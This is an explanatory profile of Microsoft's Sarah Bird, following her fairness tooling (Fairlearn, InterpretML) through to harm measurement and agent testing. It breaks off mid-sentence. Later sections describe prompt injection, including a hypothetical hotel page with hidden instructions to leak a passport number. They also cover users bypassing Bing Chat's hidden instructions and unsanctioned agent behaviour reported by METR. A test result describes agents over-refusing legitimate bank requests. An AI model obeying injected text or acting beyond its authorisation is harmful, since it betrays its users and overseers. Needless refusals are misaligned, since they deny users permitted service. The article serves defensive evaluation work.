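# Sarah Bird on the move from fairness tooling to frontier-model safety

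## Bird's fairness and interpretability work before 2023

Sarah Bird is a computer scientist and Microsoft's Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI, the company's name for the principles, reviews, tests and safeguards meant to make its AI systems trustworthy. Her teams look for new ways AI products can fail, build tests for those failures, and turn the tests and countermeasures into tools for Microsoft's developers and customers. Much of this work now concerns generative models, which produce open-ended text, images or other content rather than a score or a category. The strongest are called frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

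Before 2023, most of the systems Bird worked on produced a score or a category, such as whether to approve a loan or whether two photographs show the same face. The work covered fairness, mainly whether a system serves some groups of people worse than others, and interpretability, meaning methods for explaining why a model produces its outputs.

### From operating systems to AI ethics

Bird trained as a systems engineer. In college Bird worked at IBM on the Xbox 360 processor, then wrote a doctoral thesis at Berkeley on operating systems that adjust their own resource allocation, according to Bird's podcast interview in Syntax's *Is Responsible AI Possible?* (2025). Bird then became a postdoc at Microsoft Research in New York and worked on contextual bandits, algorithms that learn by running small experiments on users. A news site might offer a reader who likes cats a story about the musical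 "Cats", record whether the reader clicks, and adjust the next choice.

Some potential customers wanted to use the technology for job interviews and insurance claims. In a 2020 Microsoft feature, Bird recalled wondering whether experimenting in those settings was ethical at all. An applicant can lose a job because of a failed experiment in hiring, whereas a reader of a news site only sees a dull headline. Bird took the question to colleagues. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, a workshop paper by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, set out unanswered questions about systems that experiment on people autonomously, and argued that they were urgent because transport and healthcare were among the areas affected.

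Two of the co-authors, Hanna Wallach and Kate Crawford, also helped form FATE, Microsoft's research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Accounts of its founding differ. A press release from EIN Presswire (2026) credits Bird with founding the group in 2017. CTech's *Bird’s eye view*, an interview from August 2023, dates the founding to 2016, and the World Economic Forum's *Kate Crawford* lists Crawford as a co-founder. Microsoft's profile *Sarah Bird* calls her "one of the founding researchers", which is the safer wording.

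According to CTech, Bird joined Microsoft in 2013 and spent about a year and a half at Facebook between 2017 and 2019. Bird's job at Facebook was to move research into production. Bird said in the TWIML AI Podcast's *Responsible AI in Practice with Sarah Bird* that this included working on PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and starting ONNX, a format for moving models between such libraries. A speaker biography, O'Reilly's *Sarah Bird*, also lists work on AI fairness. By late 2019 Bird was back at Microsoft as a program manager for Azure Machine Learning, the company's cloud service for building and running models. The job there was to turn fairness and interpretability research into products.

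### Fairlearn

Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for detecting and reducing differences in how a predictive model treats groups of people. It began as a Microsoft project in May 2018 and moved to independent governance in 2021, according to *Fairlearn* (2023) by Weerts, Dudík and colleagues. Bird led its product development, according to TWIML's biography *Sarah Bird*, and co-wrote the white paper that first described its scope. Other researchers, four of them at Microsoft, developed its core algorithm.

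A developer using Fairlearn first chooses how to group people, for instance by sex or age, and a measure of performance such as accuracy. Fairlearn then computes that measure separately for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation. To close a gap between groups, the developer picks a fairness metric and runs a mitigation algorithm. One kind repeatedly reweights the training data and retrains the model. Bird, Dudík and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Fairlearn* that after 10 to 20 rounds, this process yields a model that meets the chosen fairness constraint with as little loss of performance as possible. The process can also yield several models, some more accurate and some with less disparity, and the developer has to choose among them.

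The reweighting rests on a piece of optimisation theory. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, set up a game between two players with the payoff

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + λᵀ(Mμ(Q) − c).

Here Q is a mixture of models, err(Q) is its error rate, and the bracket measures how far Q exceeds each fairness constraint. The list λ contains a penalty for each violation. One player picks models to make L small, while the other raises the penalties on constraints that the current model breaks. The penalties are converted into weights on individual training examples, so an ordinary training algorithm with no built-in fairness constraints can make the first player's moves. The game stops when neither player could gain much by changing strategy. The resulting classifier is randomised. It draws one model from the mixture for each decision, so two identical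 applicants can get different decisions.

Whether a model counts as fair depends on the metric, and reasonable metrics can conflict. Demographic parity requires a model to approve the same share of every group. Equalized odds requires the approval rate to be the same across groups among people who deserve approval, and also among people who do not. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, with 60 creditworthy applicants in group A and 40 in group B. If its model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants and 10% of the rest in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because it approves 58 applicants from group A and 42 from group B.

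| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 |
| Other applicants approved | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| All approvals | 58 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Creditworthy among those approved | 54 of 58 (93%) | 36 of 42 (86%) |

The model satisfies equalized odds because its error rates match across the two groups, but it fails demographic parity by 16 percentage points. A perfect model would widen the gap to 20 points, because it would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. To equalise approvals, the lender must refuse some creditworthy people in group A, approve some uncreditworthy people in group B, or do both.

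Whether the lender should do so is a judgment that depends on where the difference between 60 and 40 comes from and what the loans are for. In the CTech interview, Bird argued for looking beyond accuracy, because a credit model can predict correctly from its data and still seem unfair when it reinforces an existing imbalance. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that demographic parity allows a model to judge one group carefully and the other at random, as long as the approval rates match.

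The conflict also makes Fairlearn's best-known trial hard to interpret. The accounting firm EY tested the toolkit on a lending model and found that approval rates for men and women differed by 15.3 percentage points. Microsoft reported that retraining reduced the gap to 0.43 points and maintained overall accuracy. That is good evidence that a developer can close a chosen gap with little loss of accuracy. But the original gap was about as large as the one in the invented example, where the two groups had identical error rates. Microsoft did not publish EY's error rates by sex, so readers cannot tell whether it was the right gap to close.

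In 2019, Bird described two limits of the technique: it worked on one metric at a time, and a model that evened out results between men and women might not do so for age groups. Fairlearn grew out of the code for the 2018 algorithm, but when some of the algorithm's inventors took it to industry, they found that few practitioners needed to repair a yes-or-no classifier and many needed help measuring unfairness. Bird, Dudík and colleagues say this is why assessment became a central part of the toolkit.

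### InterpretML

Disaggregated evaluation can reveal a gap between groups, but it doesn't show which features of the data drive a model's predictions. Bird also led product development of InterpretML, an open-source toolkit that offers two ways to identify those features.

The first is to build a model that people can inspect directly, which the developers call a glassbox. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced one called the Explainable Boosting Machine. It has the form

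g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ),

where y is the outcome, g converts it to a suitable scale, and each fⱼ is a curve for a single feature such as age or income. To predict, the model looks up each feature's contribution and adds them. Anyone can plot the curve for age and see what the model makes of it. (The model can also include terms for pairs of features.)

Such transparency sacrificed little accuracy on the five datasets that Nori and colleagues tested. They scored models by how well they rank cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The inspectable model scored 0.916 on heart disease, against 0.870 for XGBoost, a popular opaque method, and 0.975 on credit fraud, against XGBoost's 0.981. However, all five datasets were tables with at most 30 columns. The approach is much less useful for photographs or prose, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

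The second approach estimates which inputs matter to the outputs of a black box, a model that nobody can read. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, later a Microsoft researcher, demonstrated its value with a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. Many machine-learning experts said they trusted the classifier, and some guessed that it was looking at pointed teeth. Fewer than half mentioned the background as a possible factor until Ribeiro showed them explanations of the classifier's predictions.

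### What Bird expected of the tools in 2019

Bird presented both toolkits in a TWIML AI Podcast interview recorded at Microsoft's Ignite conference and released on December 4, 2019. "There's no magic button here," Bird told the host, Sam Charrington, adding that no single test would reveal everything about a model. Charrington objected that tools encourage people to think less about what lies underneath. Bird agreed completely, saying that once a tool flags problems, people come to rely on the flag, and a fairness check becomes one more compliance test that "says green". Bird's team therefore designed dashboards for exploring a model rather than tools that issue verdicts.

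Later evidence suggests that the worry was justified and that the design only partly addressed it. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched eleven practitioners try Fairlearn and a similar IBM toolkit for the first time, on a model for deciding which students should get tutoring. They also surveyed a larger group. They found cases of misuse, which they attributed largely to how little time organisations allow for fairness work. Practitioners wanted more help relating the metrics to a real setting and explaining the results to non-technical colleagues.

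Bird most wanted people to slow down when choosing a metric. Researchers had published so many fairness metrics (Bird recalled a paper that listed 21) that a newcomer who began with them would be lost. Bird advised starting from the application domain. A team building a hiring system should ask experts in employment, and even its own legal department, what fairness means in hiring, and only then search the literature for metrics that match. In the loan example, the team and the experts it consulted would have to decide whether the 16-point gap counts as a defect.

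When asked who in a company should own this work, Bird compared it with security. Every software developer has to think about security but doesn't need to know the state of the art. Specialists handle the hard problems, and lawyers and compliance staff also have a role. Similarly, a developer should know that a model needs a fairness metric and can ask an expert which one. Bird wanted the process to enforce such requirements, so that a model reached customers only after it had passed validation tests and a person had looked at the results.

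Charrington brought up Cynthia Rudin, a Duke professor who argues against black-box models where someone's life or liberty is at stake, and asked whether tools for explaining such models encourage their use in the wrong places. Bird did not think the industry had settled the question. Bird replied that interpretability was one way to be sure a model does the right thing, but "we also could have more robust testing regimes", since engineers already build safety-critical systems on technology they do not understand in every detail.

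The husky classifier exposes a weakness in the argument. That model would pass a test on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies on grass. It would fail only if somebody thought to include a wolf on grass, and an explanation of the model's predictions is one way to get that idea. Testing can replace understanding to the extent that testers foresee the conditions of use. For large generative models, though, a model simple enough to read was never an option, and the 2023 harm-measurement framework relied on testing.

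### Three kinds of fairness harm

A fairness-related harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups, allocates resources or opportunities unfairly among them, or demeans, stereotypes or omits them. Bird described these three kinds of harm in September 2025, in Pioneers of AI's *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*, and credited the scheme to Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. A speech-to-text system that transcribes one accent better than another has a quality-of-service problem. A system that offers loans to some people and withholds them from others may have an allocation problem. A system that makes stereotyping comments about women or leaves a whole group out of a list causes representation harm, which Bird said turns up "a ton" in generative AI.

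Fairlearn was built for the first two kinds of harm. The 2020 white paper had already named stereotyping, denigration and over- or underrepresentation as harms, giving the example of software that translates a gender-neutral Turkish sentence as "She is a nurse", but it stated that Fairlearn could mitigate them only indirectly. Calculating an error rate requires a right answer for each case, while a stereotyping remark has to be recognised and judged before it can be counted.

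Bird limited the three kinds to how a system behaves, leaving aside whether its use has unequal effects on society, for example by reinforcing "traditional power structures". Bird accepted that some people would call such effects unfair, but excluded them from what Microsoft measures as fairness when it puts responsible AI into practice. This limit is attractive because a product team can test behaviour before release. The boundary is not entirely clear, though, because Bird's own point that accurate predictions by credit models can reinforce an imbalance already depends on a view about the society that produced the data.

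### Gender and emotion prediction

Microsoft's facial-recognition service is a test of that limit. Bird traced the company's concern with it to Gender Shades, an academic study showing that facial analysis worked less well for dark-skinned women than for everyone else. That is a quality-of-service harm, and the usual remedy is better data. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described this remedy for another product in a company post (Microsoft, 2022). After a study found that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones, the company brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied speech.

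Microsoft instead withdrew some features of the face service, including the prediction of emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It stopped offering these to new customers on June 21, 2022 and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using them. Fortune (2022) identified Bird as the writer of the post on Microsoft's Azure blog that announced new limits on access to facial recognition. The post objects to emotion prediction because it raises privacy concerns, "emotions" has no agreed definition, and any link between expression and feeling does not hold across uses, regions and populations. It adds that customers could misuse predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people or deny them services.

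Speaking personally in 2025, Bird put the objection more simply, saying that a smile does not show that a person is happy and a face does not reveal a person's gender identity. Disaggregated evaluation cannot resolve this objection, because it compares a model's outputs with correct answers, which a photograph does not contain. A model that was equally accurate for every group would still be guessing. Bird's case against gender prediction overlaps with quality of service, because Bird also said that it works for many people and fails for others. But Microsoft looked outside the three kinds of harm for a remedy, asking whether the feature was fit for its purpose and how customers might abuse it.

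Bird said in 2025 that detecting a smile, as opposed to happiness, might be a reasonable use of AI, but Microsoft had already retired smile detection along with the other capabilities on the list. Doubts about validity cannot explain that decision, or the removal of hair and makeup detection, since hair and makeup are plainly visible. Of the reasons in the 2022 post, only the risk of misuse applies to these features. Microsoft also kept the withdrawn capabilities for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind and low-vision people, so the decision depended on who would use the predictions and for what. The same post recommended Fairlearn for face verification, which stayed on sale to approved customers.

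## How fairness measurement became testing for generative AI

Fairlearn relied on recorded correct answers, which don't exist for a chatbot's open-ended replies. Microsoft's method for judging such replies grew out of fairness research led by Hanna Wallach, who had earlier been Bird's co-author.

### From fairness-related harms to Bing Chat

Wallach runs a small applied science team at Microsoft Research. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Measuring and mitigating harms with Hanna Wallach*, Wallach recalled hearing about GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, in the summer of 2022. In a quick internal evaluation, the model was more fluent than GPT-3 and reasoned better, but it still stereotyped people and made things up. A couple of months later, Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its search engine as Bing Chat, and Wallach became research lead for the work on harmful content. Bird led the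 cross-company team charged with developing the new Bing responsibly, according to TWIML's biography.

Wallach's team had spent the previous eight months on a framework for measuring fairness-related harms. For Bing Chat, the team had to extend it to multi-turn conversations on any subject and to harmful content unrelated to fairness, such as threats of violence.

The team kept its way of defining harms. It drew up taxonomies based on social science and linguistics, then used them to write templates with blanks. One template asks how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person is wrong. Filling the blanks with "Arab man" and "sinful" tests whether the chatbot will stigmatise an ethnic group. Replacing "sinful" with "will expose her to terrorism" tests for stereotyping. If the sister is gay and the partner is a woman, the test concerns sexuality.

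The team built its own tests because existing ones didn't meet its needs. Many public benchmarks measured "bias" or "toxicity" without defining them clearly or accounting for context. For example, a chatbot may describe violence when it recaps a film, but it should not threaten the user. Wallach found that adapting a benchmark to a particular product was often no easier than building a new one.

### Identify, measure and mitigate

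Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets out three stages for dealing with a harm. A team identifies the harm by finding individual cases, measures how common and severe it is, and mitigates it. The team then measures again to see whether the fix worked.

Red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults before others do, belongs to the first stage. Microsoft described its red teaming of Bing Chat in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. More than 20 specialists in fields such as law, security and policy first probed GPT-4 without Microsoft's safeguards. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat in weekly sprints, with the safeguards in place, and found risks that the first group had missed. Microsoft wrote that the sprints did not replace measurement at scale, but that their examples seeded larger test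 sets.

Red teaming can't show how common a harm is, because red teamers go looking for failures and some are better at it than others. Bird admitted on Pioneers of AI to being "just horrible at red teaming" and getting only "rainbows and kittens" out of the systems. If Bird and an expert each made 50 attempts on the same chatbot, Bird might record no failures and the expert 20. Microsoft couldn't use either number to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter a failure.

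Attack success rates are a poor basis even for ranking systems by safety unless the tests are comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, including Wallach, argued that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions drawn about which system is safer. Some compare unlike things, and others use measurements of doubtful validity.

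For the third stage, Wallach listed filters on training data, inputs and outputs; hidden instructions added to the user's message; and further training on human preferences. Most products combine several of these, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If they aren't enough, Wallach said, a company can delay or cancel the release.

### The 2023 framework

Bird and Wallach were among 17 co-authors of a paper from October 2023 that automated the measurement stage. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, described a test with five steps:

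1. Experts on a particular harm write conversation templates, a list of values for the blanks, and guidelines for grading.
2. A language model takes a completed template as its instructions and plays the user.
3. The system under test replies. The testers need no access to its inner workings.
4. Another model reads the conversation and grades it against the guidelines, giving a score and a written reason.
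5. Software calculates the defect rate, which is the share of test outputs that meet a written definition of unacceptable behaviour.

If the experts rate violent content from 1 to 10 and decide that 7 or more is unacceptable, the formula is

defect rate = (conversations rated 7 or higher) / (all test conversations).

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 could raise the rate without any change in the system. The choice of definition therefore matters as much as the choice of metric did in Fairlearn. Magooda and colleagues describe this choice as closely tied to the policies of the organisation that builds the system.

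The result also depends on how well the grading model follows the guidelines. To check this, the researchers collected 266 answers that were supposed to rely only on a supplied text. Human evaluators and GPT-4 each scored the answers for groundedness, from 1 (no support in the text) to 5 (full support).

| | Human and GPT-4 scores | Two scorers picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 60% | 20% |
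| Within one point | 80.5% | 52% |
| Within two points | 93.6% | 76% |

The right-hand column is a calculation for comparison that assumes each scorer picks all five scores equally often. GPT-4 did much better, but in about 17 of the 266 cases its score was at least three points from the human's. The guidelines may partly explain these gaps, because they defined the two ends of the scale but told the grader to choose any whole number from 1 to 5 when the text did not make the score clear.

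Magooda and colleagues called these results preliminary. They had not measured how often two people agree with each other, so it is unclear how much better than 60% a grader could do. They also wrote that they run agreement checks for every type of harm, but they published figures only for groundedness.

They then compared three unnamed models, with GPT-4 as both simulated user and grader. These are some of the defect rates they found in 2023:

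| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Reproducing song lyrics | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Reproducing books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Revealing hidden instructions | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

The models differ enough on song lyrics to guide a choice between them, but the 1.7-point gap on hateful content may be noise. Magooda and colleagues did not report how many conversations they used for each figure, but even with 1,000 per model, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. They concluded that Models 2 and 3 might suit real products better, partly because those models reproduced less protected material. This is true of songs and news, but Model 1 reproduced books half as often as the other two.

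### What a single rate can hide

The 2023 comparison gives one figure per model for "hateful or unfair content", with no breakdown by the group the content concerns. To see what such a figure can conceal, suppose a team runs 200 test conversations on each of two chatbots, half mentioning group A and half mentioning group B.

| | Defects, group A | Defects, group B | Overall defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
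| First chatbot | 4 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 14% |
| Second chatbot | 14 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 14% |

The chatbots have the same overall defect rate, but the first is six times as likely to produce a defect when the conversation mentions group B as when it mentions group A. Disaggregated evaluation was designed to find such gaps. The wrong fix can also lower the overall rate. If a new filter removed all four of the first chatbot's defects for group A and none for group B, the rate would fall to 12% and the team could report progress.

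A team using the 2023 method could split the results by group. The group's name is often one of the values that fill a template's blanks, so the software already has it. The main drawback is that the team would need a larger test set. With 200 conversations split among ten groups, each group would get only 20, and a 14% defect rate would mean about three defects per group, too few to compare.

A harder problem is that the blanks identify the group a conversation is about, whereas Fairlearn compared the groups of people a system made predictions about. Testing whether a chatbot works worse for speakers of a certain dialect would require the model playing the user to write in that dialect. Magooda and colleagues warn that it may fail to reproduce the language of some demographic groups, and that the tests would then underestimate harm to marginalised people. The grader could introduce a similar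 error. People with different experiences judge the same text differently, so a grading model that agrees well with human graders on average may still recognise insults against some groups less reliably than others.

The problem was still open in 2025. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, by Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, again including Wallach, says that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits cannot give assurances about performance for different user groups. It lists the 2023 framework among newer, more interactive approaches but says large gaps remain.

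### Bird's claim about GitHub Copilot

Bird's own account of the transition emphasizes an earlier product more than fairness research. When Pioneers of AI asked how Microsoft could ship AI quickly and still be careful, Bird said the necessary systems had taken years to build. Some were already running at scale for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Microsoft had to adapt them to new risks, but "we did not just start from scratch."

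The timing fits other evidence. Wallach's framework was eight months old when the Bing Chat work began, and Wallach heard about GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. According to the Frontier Model Forum case study, Microsoft learned of the model in October, which is still before ChatGPT. The abstract of Bird's June 2023 QCon New York keynote, *Building and Using Generative AI Responsibly*, describes GitHub Copilot and Bing Chat as resting on the same responsible AI foundation in Azure. Bird and Wallach seem to be describing different contributions to the later work. Copilot supplied systems that could run tests and safeguards at scale, and the fairness work supplied a way to define what to test for. Neither said that the new tests used Fairlearn's code.

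An early start does not show that the tests were good enough, however. Wallach acknowledged that early users could get around Bing Chat's hidden instructions by asking it to ignore them. Magooda, Bird and colleagues also describe defect rates as relative in the 2023 paper. Developers can use them to compare two systems on the same test set, or one system before and after a fix, but not to measure how often harm occurs in real use. Many of the test conversations were designed to provoke a particular harm, so a rate of 14% does not mean that 14% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

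A defect rate of zero means that the system failed none of the current tests, not that it is safe. Even if those tests were a random sample of real conversations, a system that passed all 200 could have a true defect rate of up to about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, or 15,000 defects in a million conversations. The tests also leave out failures that nobody has thought of, like the wolf on grass in the husky example.

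Magooda and colleagues advise treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound, since missing a harmful text is probably worse than flagging a harmless one. This is a sensible precaution, but the true amount could be lower than the measured one. They saw the grading model justify a defect by citing parts of a conversation that did not exist, and errors of that kind raise the measured rate.

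### From expert templates to written requirements

By September 2024, Microsoft was offering customers a version of this method in Azure AI Studio. Bird told Ray, in *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, that groups of experts regularly audited the tests to check that the scores matched human ratings. She called evaluation "the most important thing in responsible AI right now", because without measurement Microsoft would not know whether its mitigations worked.

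The next change in testing was a response to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little review of each step. Bird explained to Pioneers of AI that the user of a chat system can check every reply. Checking every step an agent takes would defeat the purpose of automation, so developers need to invest far more in automated tests. Those tests also have to match the agent's job. A customer-service agent might have to pay refunds below a certain amount and pass suspected fraud to a person, and a general test for toxicity would not show whether it did either.

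On June 2, 2026, Microsoft released ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), an open-source tool that turns written requirements into tests. Microsoft's profile of Bird credits the release to Bird and her team. The technical announcement, Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, does not list Bird among the contributors, but it does list five authors of the 2023 paper, including Magooda and Wallach. The two methods have the same basic structure:

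| | 2023 framework | ASSERT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining bad behaviour | Experts write definitions and guidelines for each harm | A model drafts a list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours from the developer's description, and people can edit it |
| Creating tests | A model plays the user, following expert templates | A model generates prompts and conversations across conditions that the developer chooses |
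| Evidence collected | The conversation | The conversation, tool calls and intermediate steps |
| Grading | A model applies expert guidelines | A model applies the list of behaviours and cites the action behind each verdict |
| Result | A defect rate for each harm | Separate rates for different kinds of failure |

The separate rates can reveal when a system avoids forbidden actions by refusing to do anything, which a single defect rate can't detect. In August 2026, Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* reported a trial on a demonstration agent for bank support. Some of the simulated customers tried to pressure the agent into acting without proper authority. Stricter written instructions and a separate classifier that screened requests each eliminated the forbidden actions in 120 test cases. But the agent mishandled legitimate requests, for instance by refusing them, 47% of the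 time with the stricter instructions and 27% of the time with the classifier. Microsoft noted that results on synthetic cases do not show how often such failures happen in production.

ASSERT could also expose a gap like the one between 4 and 24 defects, but only if the developer names the relevant conditions, because the tool spreads its tests over those. Its viewer can also break down results by such conditions, according to the project's code page, responsibleai's *ASSERT*. Microsoft's examples of conditions include the type of task, the persona and the available tools, but not demographic groups. However, one of Microsoft's sample projects, a travel-planning agent, does test for stereotyped assumptions about a traveller's age, disability or family status.

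The biggest change since 2023 is that a model now writes the first draft of the definitions, though there is little evidence for this step. Microsoft says ASSERT follows the method in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). (This is a different Agarwal from the one who worked on Fairlearn's algorithm.) In that method, several AI agents review the literature, simulate a panel of experts and draft a detailed specification. The draft for hate speech included a slot for the target group, with values such as race, religion and disability, which is what a team would need to split its results by group.

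Two human experts, one assessing the drafts on hate speech and the other those on empathy in chatbots, each spent about 15 hours. The hate-speech expert gave the agents' draft 1 out of 5 for clarity, 2 for how easily someone could turn it into a measurement, and 3 for detail. A version that the researchers had adapted from a published human definition scored 1 on all three, so the machine draft was no worse, but neither was ready to use. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues present the drafts as starting points for people to revise, and ASSERT allows for this but can't ensure that a hurried team does it.

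The evidence on grading is better. Across more than ten types of behaviour, Microsoft found that its grading models typically agreed with human reviewers 80% to 90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time. This human baseline was missing in 2023. The earlier 60% figure required an exact match on a five-point scale, which is harder than agreeing on whether something is a violation, so the difference between 60% and 90% does not show that graders improved. Microsoft also cautions that grading models vary in strictness and that an ASSERT result is not a certificate of compliance.

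Microsoft has since put more emphasis on human experts again. In *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, a Microsoft post from December 3, Jaloza (2026) argued that fixed reference answers cover only some of what an agent might produce, and that domain experts should refine the criteria for judging it.

When ASSERT came out in June 2026, Bird told TechCrunch that evaluations were "absolutely critical to making good decisions" and that a trustworthy system needed many more tests specific to its application (*New Microsoft tool lets devs spin up AI behavior tests*). Later that month, *Evaluation is one of the most important tools* (Mukherjee, 2026) quoted Bird from the CAIO Connect podcast as calling evaluation "honestly still one of the hardest problems."

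## How Bird relates present harms, misuse and speculative risks

The harms that Bird's teams test for differ in who causes them and how much evidence there is for them. Present harms are faults already seen in working systems, such as a chatbot that stereotypes a group or invents a fact. Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system for purposes such as fraud. Speculative risks are harms that more capable AI might cause but that nobody had observed when the risk was described. The usual example is AI escaping human control.

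These can overlap. Building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would be misuse, and it remains a speculative risk until somebody does it.

### The categories Bird uses

In September 2025, when Syntax asked about programmers who find AI frightening, Bird sorted the risks by cause, using three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts. Malfunctions include insecure code and made-up facts. Misuse includes automated hacking. Systemic risks are effects on society as a whole, such as people losing their livelihoods. Bird said that "we do need to be concerned about all of these types of risks."

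Speculative risk has no separate category in this scheme. The January 2025 edition of the safety report listed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, although researchers had documented bias for years and had not yet seen a serious loss of control. This grouping suits a testing team, which can look for signs of both. But it doesn't help anyone decide how much effort to spend on a harm nobody has seen compared with one that happens every day.

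Some critics think companies get the balance between present harms and speculative risks wrong. In *Meet the Woman in Charge of Responsible AI at Microsoft* (Kertscher, 2024), Berhan Taye, a Stanford researcher on technology and social justice, said the doom tech companies predict "is actually here" for communities that automated systems already harm. Bird said in the same profile that there would be no "exciting AI future" unless people worked out how to build AI safely, which links the present and the future without ranking them. The CAIO Connect Podcast's summary of its 2026 interview with Bird, *Why Evaluators Will Define The Future of AI*, says that present harms matter as much as future ones, but this may not be Bird's wording.

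Bird told Syntax that the upheaval in jobs is one of the things that "keeps me up most at night". She expects work to be better in the end, but many occupations will have to change at once and people will have to retrain. Red teams can't test a product for this disruption, and Bird leaves society-wide effects out of what Microsoft measures as fairness, so in practice her programme deals mostly with malfunctions and misuse.

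### One red team, several lines of defence

Traditional red teams in computer security look for ways to break into a system. Bird told Pioneers of AI in September 2025 that Microsoft's AI red team also looks for stereotyping and leaks of sensitive data, and was "starting to prepare" for models that could supply information about chemical or biological weapons. On Microsoft's research podcast, Wallach had earlier listed both stereotyping and the rapid consolidation of technical knowledge, which could be dangerous in the wrong hands, among early GPT-4 risks.

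One team can test for both present harms and misuse because the basic method is to try to get the system to produce the bad output. But the same failure rate can be acceptable for one and dangerous for the other. A chatbot that fails in 0.1% of attempts might score well on a stereotyping test. A person who wants weapon instructions can keep trying, however, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is about 63%.

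Such persistence takes less effort with automation. Bird's red team uses a tool called PyRIT to turn one idea for an attack into many variants. Bird said the tool was less clever than the experts but good enough for her to break systems with. In April 2025, Microsoft launched a red-teaming agent that lets customers choose the risks and the difficulty of the attacks, according to Verdict (2025).

A low defect rate therefore gives little protection against a determined attacker, and Bird relies on several groups with different jobs. The first two columns of the table below show how Bird divides the duties, and the other two apply that division to two examples.

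| Who | Duty | Stereotyping | Weapon instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Check for dangerous new capabilities and build in safeguards | Train the model to avoid it | Test what the model knows and train it to refuse |
| Platform | Add real-time guardrails and monitor for abuse | Block the reply | Block the reply and notice repeated attempts |
| User | Review the output | Spot it and discard it | None, since the user is the attacker |
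| Regulators and academics | Help set standards for use | Define acceptable treatment | Define unacceptable capabilities |

The user's duty relies on good intentions, so when a user misuses the system, more of the responsibility for preventing harm falls on the developer and the platform. This division of responsibility also gives no direct role to people who are affected by a system but don't use it, so they depend on the other groups to look after their interests.

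### Prompt injection and agents

A prompt injection attack feeds an AI system text that makes it depart from its developer's instructions. In Bird's example, a developer tells a chatbot to answer only coding questions, and a user types something that gets it to answer other questions. Bird also calls this a "jailbreak", although many security researchers use that word only for attempts to get past a model's safety training.

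Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which a website treats text from a form as a command to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. But a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to separate the two.

Attackers can also hide text in a website or document that the system will read later. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains invisible instructions to send the hotel the traveller's passport number. If the agent complies, Bird's categories of malfunction and misuse both apply, because somebody has misused a web page to make the agent malfunction and harm its own user.

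A chatbot's user can often catch a strange reply, but an agent may send a passport number before the user sees anything. Bird pointed out that every tool an agent calls gives attackers another way in, and that an agent can also get confused and go off task without being attacked. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one error.

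Bird would keep people in control but change when they intervene. An agent can ask for approval before a high-stakes action, while automated checks keep it on task the rest of the time. If it asked too often, people would click through the requests as they do with cookie notices. On Syntax, Bird imagined programmers who no longer read code and instead design and approve the tests it must pass. If the tests are good enough, Bird asked, "why do you need to inspect inside of it?"

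Bird had given much the same reply in 2019 to the argument against black-box models. The reply is weaker here because someone planting hidden instructions looks for a condition that the testers missed.

In August 2026, the evaluation group METR documented unsanctioned behaviour by OpenAI's agents. Two months later, Microsoft announced tools that assess each agent's risk and can block its changes, require a person to step in or shut it down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*). The company now treats agents as possible insider threats, according to *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026). This is Microsoft's position, not a statement by Bird, but it fits her 2025 view that oversight has to continue while an agent runs.

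### Safety as product quality

When Pioneers of AI asked how to balance speed against safety, Bird said the framing was "kind of wrong". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

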